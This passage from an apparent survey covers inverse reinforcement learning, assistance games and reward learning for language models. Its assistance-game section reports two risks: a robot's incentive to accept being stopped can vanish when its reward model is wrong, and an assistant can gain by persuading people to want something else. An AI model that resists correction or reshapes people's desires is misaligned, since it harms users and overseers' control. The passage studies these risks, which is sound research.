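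One model they consider is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp[β·Q*(s, a)]. Here Q* is the value of the action if every later choice is optimal, and a larger β means less noise. The noisy expert from earlier sections, who earns an entropy bonus, differs slightly because that expert expects to keep randomising.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
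|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong noise level only |
| Entropy bonus | Wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | Wrong noise level only |

Suppose that three restaurants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone who visits them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that the first is the best, but wrongly ranks the third above the second. Even the weaker assumption that people most often take the action they consider best fails for a smoker who wants to quit but usually lights up.

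None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a nearly correct value can give a reward that is far from correct, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had suspected in their previous paper. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any error in the discount factor, however small, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

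Their explanation uses a person who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Suppose the stop gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing else matters. The person's discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits the person's choices gives −179 for going to the stop and +200 for going on from there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1, which is correct. With the true factor of 0.89, it is worth −1, so a planner that uses the inferred reward will skip the stop. The two large numbers come from a shaping term, which cancels only if the planner uses the discount factor the learner assumed.

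A sensible learner would be unlikely to return rewards of −179 and +200 when 1 and 0 fit equally well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad reward among all those that fit counts as failure. Limiting the rewards the learner considers may remove the bad ones, provided the true reward remains.

### Experiments with imperfect models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too construct a case where a tiny error in the human model ruins the inference, but the person in it has odd habits at exactly the actions that the learner happened to record. They then assume that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, this excludes people who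 come to like an option less as θ grows and then like it more again. The error in the inferred parameters then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ],

where θ* and π* are the person's true parameters and policy, θ̃ is the estimate, and π̃ is the policy that the learner's model predicts for someone with parameters θ*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

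Hong and colleagues first tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated chance or were still learning the task. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate their play. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate.

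The learner in these experiments had to infer only one number, which removes most of the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's examples. Hong and colleagues also assume that perfect knowledge of the person's planner would leave only one possible reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible. An imperfect human model can be good enough to find a landing pad, but that is little evidence that it would be good enough for a learner that has to consider every reward a person might have.

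### The person as a teacher

People who know a machine is learning from them can teach it deliberately instead of just acting as usual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that quietly making a cup of coffee is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. It is better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. They also note that the robot should not adopt the person's reward as its own, since a robot that learns someone wants coffee should fetch it for them, not want to drink it.

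Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a Markov game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions. Only the person knows θ, but both know how likely each value is at the start. Because the robot's only aim is to earn reward for the person, it has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it. Researchers now usually call these games assistance games.

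In their main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. A person who thinks ahead makes one of each instead, which leads the robot to make 50 of each:

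| Person makes | Person's items are worth | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and by symmetry it is better than making two paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. An expert acting alone would make one of each only at θ = 0.5, so a person who knows about the robot has a reason to violate ordinary IRL's assumption of optimal behaviour. Averaged over θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it makes no difference unless θ is near 0.5.

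Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger effect in simulations where a simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time and the robot then continued alone. An expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher also visited other good places. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot lost significantly less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. The teachers were programs that knew how the robot learned, so the result does not show how well people would teach.

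### Should a robot expect to be taught?

If people are teaching, a robot can learn more by interpreting their actions as lessons. But some people will just do the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that in any game with shared rewards, a robot that may be wrong about whether people are teaching is safer taking them literally, as if they were not. Their experiments with human data support this.

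Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns stacking blocks to build one of two shapes, here called A and B. Two blocks are in place. For A, the next block has to go at the side, and for B it can go at the side or on top. If the robot starts with probability b that the person wants A, and then sees a block placed at the side, a literal reading raises the probability to

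2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability and completes B. A block on top would also have led the robot to complete B. Someone who wants A cannot prevent this, and would do no better if the robot assumed they were perfectly rational.

A robot reasons differently if it expects to be taught. It assumes that a person who wants B and knows the robot is watching will place the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. If the person places the block at the side instead, the robot infers that they want A. The table shows how often each robot builds the wrong shape if a quarter of people want A.

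| | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 25% | 37.5% |
| Person teaches | 25% | 0% |

When each robot is wrong about the person, the literal one errs less often (25% against 37.5%), in line with Milli and Dragan's theorem. But the other robot makes fewer mistakes overall if more than a third of people teach. It also lets anyone who learns how it works get the shape they want, which is Lazarski and Fisac's main point. Their method finds the exact best strategies only in games where a single action can reveal the goal.

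### Larger games and wrong assumptions

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to planning for a single agent that cannot observe θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. Most early work still considered about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

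*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a one-step game that a person and an assistant play T times. Together, the two earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a total shortfall of order T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round halves when T grows 16-fold. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The person has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after each round, which a robot learning only from behaviour would not.

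Assistance games appeal to safety researchers partly because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey when they tell it to stop, since the instruction is evidence that it is doing something wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this reason can disappear if the robot's model of possible rewards contains an error. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience depends on less, such as one small component that engineers can verify.

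A system that maximises its estimate of someone's reward may also have a reason to change what they want. Suppose satisfying a person's present aims is worth 1, but an assistant could persuade them to want something much easier to supply, which is worth 30 if the new desire is genuine. If the assistant assigns a 5% chance to the desire being genuine, persuasion has an expected value of 1.5 and looks like the better plan. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem and note that the case for overriding people is even stronger if they pursue their present aims badly.

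*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to raise a more basic objection. If some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be traded off on a common scale, then people have no true reward function to infer. A robot that is uncertain about which reward function a person has still assumes that the person has one. Finding a reward function that fits the person's behaviour well does not justify this assumption, because any behaviour fits some reward function.

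### Many people at once

Knowing what each person wants is not enough to determine what a system should do for all of them. Equilibrium behaviour shows what each person prefers given what the others do, which may differ from what they would choose together. Two hunters who always hunt hare may each do so only because the other does, although both would be better off if they agreed to hunt stag. A system that helps them catch more hares is acting on the preferences their behaviour shows, but if they could decide together, they would ask for help hunting stag.

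Adding up different people's inferred rewards requires a common scale, which their behaviour does not provide. Suppose a town can build a park or a library. Ann chooses parks over libraries 73% of the time, and Ben chooses libraries over parks 62% of the time. If both have noise level λ = 1, Ann prefers the park by about 1 and Ben prefers the library by about 0.5, so the sum favours the park. If Ben's noise level is 3 instead, he prefers the library by about 1.5 and the sum favours the library. A wrong noise level can therefore reverse a decision that affects two people, although it was the one error that both noisy models could tolerate when ranking policies for a single person.

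A common scale would still leave open how to combine the rewards. Suppose that three people would receive the following from three plans:

| | Ann | Ben | Cem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Plan 1 has the highest total, a majority prefers plan 2 to either alternative, and plan 3 is best for whoever does worst. Observing more of Ann, Ben and Cem's behaviour would not show which of these criteria for choosing a plan is right. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

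People who know that a system will combine their preferences also have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose for themselves and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Gibbard's theorem shows that any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes sometimes rewards strategic behaviour, unless one person dictates the result or chance plays a part. In this setting, however, people have a reason not to mislead the robot, because they can do so only by making choices they do not like.

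A follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. For instance, if a misleading choice lowers someone's reward by 1 each time they act and raises it by 0.5 each time the robot acts, they do at least as well by being honest as long as they act at least half as often as the robot. This incentive to be honest weakens as people hand over more work to the robot.

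## Imitation and learned rewards in language models

Developers of language models usually train a model to imitate answers written by people, then improve it by reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage rarely comes from those written answers, and usually comes from people's comparisons between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

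A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the state. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a human-written answer, given the tokens before it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is behavioural cloning.

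During fine-tuning, the model always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the older quadratic bound on cloning errors as a reason to learn a reward instead. Foster and colleagues' result weakens that reason for answers that receive a single overall score, because fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss and the same network for every token.

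Practice also helps less in text than in driving, because a model that can only append tokens cannot return to an earlier state. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks along a row of states and sometimes slips off. When the agent could return to the row, a learner that practised had a success rate more than 11% higher than one that saw only error-free demonstrations, but the difference was within the margin of error when it could not.

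### Comparisons are a different kind of data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model r gives each answer a score, fitted so that

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)]).

A noisy expert with λ = 1 would choose between A and B in this way. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model.

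The success of RLHF is not evidence that a learner can recover rewards from demonstrations, because RLHF learns its reward from comparisons. Each comparison includes an answer that someone judged to be worse, while a demonstration includes only the answer that the person wrote. The demonstration is therefore consistent with a reward of 1 for that exact text and 0 for any other. The success of models trained with automatic checkers is not evidence either, because the designer supplies the reward.

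Comparisons are popular because they are practical to collect at scale, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), but they are also noisy and expensive. This is one reason researchers have gone back to demonstrations and tried to infer a reward from them.

### Inferring a reward from written answers

Wulfmeier and colleagues start from the numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token, called logits, and treat them as the values Q(s, a) of a noisy expert with λ = 1. The value of a state is then V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over tokens, and the implied reward is

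r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes the implied rewards. This is the freedom of potential shaping again, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to restrict it. The method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, a version of an algorithm called IQLearn, minimises

−log π(a | s) + c·[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]²,

averaged over the tokens in the demonstrations. With c = 0 this is fine-tuning. A positive c penalises large implied rewards, which links the value of each partial answer to the value of the next.

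Experiments compared IQLearn with fine-tuning on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, using models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. IQLearn matched or slightly beat fine-tuning and produced more varied answers. In English-to-German translation, the IQLearn setting that did best on development data scored 34.6 on the test data, compared with 32.3 for fine-tuning, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. On small sets of summaries, prolonged training made the fine-tuned models worse but not the IQLearn models. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so the gain came from the extra constraint, not extra information.

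The implied rewards also correlated with standard quality scores, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. For ordinary fine-tuned models, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, as one would expect if nothing fixes the offsets. Wulfmeier and colleagues got consistent correlations only when they mixed in some of the model's own answers during training.

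They also tried GAIL, the adversarial method, and found it hard to keep stable. A language model can end its answer at any point, so if the classifier gives negative rewards, the model can learn to stop immediately. If the rewards are positive, it may keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

### A reward inside the fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is itself a special case of IQLearn. With γ = 1, the values of the intermediate states cancel along an answer, leaving

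Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Maximising the left-hand side over the demonstrations is therefore the same as maximising their probability. This does not determine the reward any further, because every choice of offsets gives the same right-hand side.

One way to obtain a usable reward is to subtract the log probability that a language model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning from the log probability it gives at the end. The model is then trained further with this difference as the reward. In tests of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of instructions, a GPT-4o judge preferred the further-trained model's responses to the fine-tuned model's 55% to 67% of the time.

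When Li and colleagues left out the subtraction and used only the final log probabilities, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. A log probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total, which favors short answers. With the subtraction, a token is rewarded if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. Further training then continues in the direction fine-tuning was already taking, which can improve a model without revealing what the writers wanted. Most of the demonstrations came from other language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about human writers.

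### When the demonstrations leave out the reasoning

Cloning has a more basic difficulty when experts publish their answers but not their reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this with RARO, a form of adversarial imitation. A model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The same model also acts as a critic, which sees this answer beside the expert's without knowing which is which, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It earns reward as the critic for being right and as the writer for fooling the critic.

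The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the experts' answers. In Countdown, the task is to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains a wide range of mathematical problems. For poetry, the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
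| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

On DeepMath, fine-tuning scored slightly below the 44.2% achieved with no training. RARO's models learned to try a combination, detect that it was wrong and go back, although no demonstration contained this behaviour. So a model that reasons in writing can recover from some mistakes even though it cannot delete them.

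This is a large advantage over cloning, but the comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned models had no reasoning to copy, while RARO's could search for reasoning that led to good answers. Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on explanations that the untrained model wrote for the experts' answers. That raised the DeepMath score to 48.6%, still well below RARO's, but cut the Countdown score to 12.5%.

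The critic remains useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. However, the critic's judgements do not describe what the experts value, and Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a fairer comparison in this respect, because their demonstrations include the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score reasoning and then trains the model on the scores. They tested three models on three sets of questions, with critics that scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last.

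With the best of these choices for each combination, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine. One model's accuracy on school mathematics was 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with fine-tuning, but only 38.4% with R-AIRL when the critic scored every token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

R-AIRL labels the model's own reasoning as good if it ends in the expert's answer and as bad if it does not. When the expert is right, an answer checker would assign the same labels. R-AIRL therefore infers the reward from the demonstrations and from its designers' assumption that the final answer is the part of the demonstration that matters. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs some assumption of this kind about the expert's aims.

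Given that assumption, the reward carries over to new questions. Fanconi and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write 16 answers to each question and selected the one with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in all 18 combinations, including those where the critic had learned from a different set of questions, with gains of up to 13 percentage points. When there were few answers to choose from, selecting by reward also worked better than selecting by the fine-tuned model's own probabilities. This comes closer than most experiments to testing what a reward adds to a copy when the task changes, although all the tasks were questions with a definite answer.

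Outside question answering, *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program that explains an expert's behaviour. People can read and check the program. In simulated control and phone-use tasks, policies trained on these rewards did well compared with strong imitation methods.

### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

A language model can also be the expert. An auditor, for example, might try to infer from a model's outputs alone what its training rewarded. Researchers can test methods for this on models whose training reward they chose.

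In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' outputs above toxic ones. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

They also used the inferred rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The table shows the probability of a toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

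| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

These results are less impressive as a test of auditing. The researchers sorted the sentences into toxic and non-toxic before the inference began, so the learner was given the distinction to look for. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular problem would not have such labels.

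The rewards were also far from unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward while fitting it. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well but scored them very differently, with some mainly punishing toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the application. It is a problem for an auditor, because the model was trained on only one reward.

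*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a way to report uncertainty about the reward inferred from a language model's outputs. The method treats the trained model's outputs as preferred to a baseline model's, and computes a probability distribution over the weights of a reward function. The wider the distribution, the more rewards fit the outputs. Even a narrow distribution is reassuring only if the assumed form of the reward function is right, because the distribution leaves out rewards of other forms.

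### Why should going through a reward help?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model used in RLHF and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. The reward model contains no information beyond what is in the comparisons, and the answers the language model generates during training add none. Yet in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that RLHF with a reward model usually gives better results, and ask why.

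They first prove that under ideal conditions it should make no difference. Suppose that every reward the learner considers is the log probability of an answer under some policy it could represent, r(ξ) = log π(ξ), where ξ is a complete answer. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then produces answers with probability proportional to

exp[r(ξ)] = π(ξ),

which is π itself. Fitting the best reward and then optimising it therefore returns the same policy as fitting the policy directly, however many comparisons there are.

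A similar result holds for demonstrations. One method, SPIN, raises the probability of human-written answers and lowers that of the model's own. In a simple version of it, the second part has no effect on average. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so

E[ ∇ log π(ξ) ] = Σ ∇π(ξ) = ∇1 = 0,

where the average is over answers from π. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning.

Swamy and colleagues tested both routes in practice by training models to summarise online posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for each. In the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison. This route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever fraction of the data they used. The reward model could also improve a model already trained directly on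 the same comparisons.

Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice made almost no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that practice makes the optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted when all the summaries came from a single model, so it does not seem to come from reward models making better use of varied data.

Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. Judging a path through a maze, for example, requires knowing only where the exit is and that nobody can walk through walls, while finding the path requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so the reward model will probably be simple. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct fitting searches all policies, so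 the equivalence proof, which requires both to search the same set, does not apply.

This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. The advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point.
- They scored summaries by their overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge must then know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. The advantage vanished.

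A much smaller reward model also chose summaries almost as well as one the size of the model that wrote them, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The evidence is indirect, partly because two-word summaries leave less room for improvement by any method. All these experiments also used comparisons, so they support the same conclusion about demonstrations only by analogy.

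A related analysis, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), finds that RLHF does better than DPO when the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour, and that DPO does better when the reward model is the one that is too limited. The analysis also proves that learning a reward can take fewer comparisons than DPO. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward learning did better when data were scarce. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' view that the benefit of learning a reward is statistical.

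RARO's results on DeepMath fit this explanation less well. Cai and colleagues say that checking an answer to these problems is about as hard as finding it, yet their learned critic helped considerably. But the critic compared two answers, which may be easier than judging one alone, and the model producing the answers could learn from reasoning that was missing from the fine-tuned model's training data. The results therefore do not refute the explanation, but they suggest that a learned reward can also help for other reasons.

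These arguments hold even if the learned reward differs from the one people have. For summaries of similar posts, a reward that is simple and ranks the model's answers well is enough. Many rewards can meet both conditions and still rank answers differently on a new kind of task.

### Models that deal with other agents

A language model answering a single question writes all the text that follows, but in a negotiation the other side writes some of it. The next state then depends on another player, so the problems of Markov games apply again.

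Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on transcripts of skilled sellers. Experienced buyers never open with an absurdly low offer, because these sellers would walk away. The transcripts therefore never show a seller walking away, and a buyer who tries such an offer on the model may get a bargain. Inferring the sellers' reward is also difficult, because a seller who concedes quickly may want to finish early or may expect this kind of buyer to leave, and transcripts with similar buyers may fit both explanations.

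None of the studies in this section compares copying with reward inference in a strategic setting. Their experts answer questions, write texts or carry out tasks alone. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers negotiation, but it trains on a reward that a program can check, so there is no need to infer one from demonstrations.

A direct test would be to fine-tune one seller on the transcripts and train another on a reward inferred from them. Training new buyers to exploit each seller as fully as possible would then give an estimate of the Nash gap. Changing the goods or the buyers' alternatives would show whether the inferred reward still described what the original sellers wanted.
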